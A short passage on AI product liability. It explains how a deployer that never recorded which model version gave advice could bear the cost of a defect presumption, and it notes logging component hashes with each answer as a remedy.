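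All these claims also depend on knowing which components were running when the app gave its advice. A court can order D to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If D refuses, the court must presume a defect unless D proves otherwise. If D never recorded its versions, it has no version records to disclose. The customer may still win, because when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts must also presume a defect that the customer shows to be likely. D then could not show that A's files were at fault, and would probably bear the cost alone. A draft by Sharif proposed signing each output to tie it to a specific model version, which would help, but the draft has expired. D can log the hashes of its model, table, adapter and index with each answer, but would have to log its cached activations separately or recompute them.
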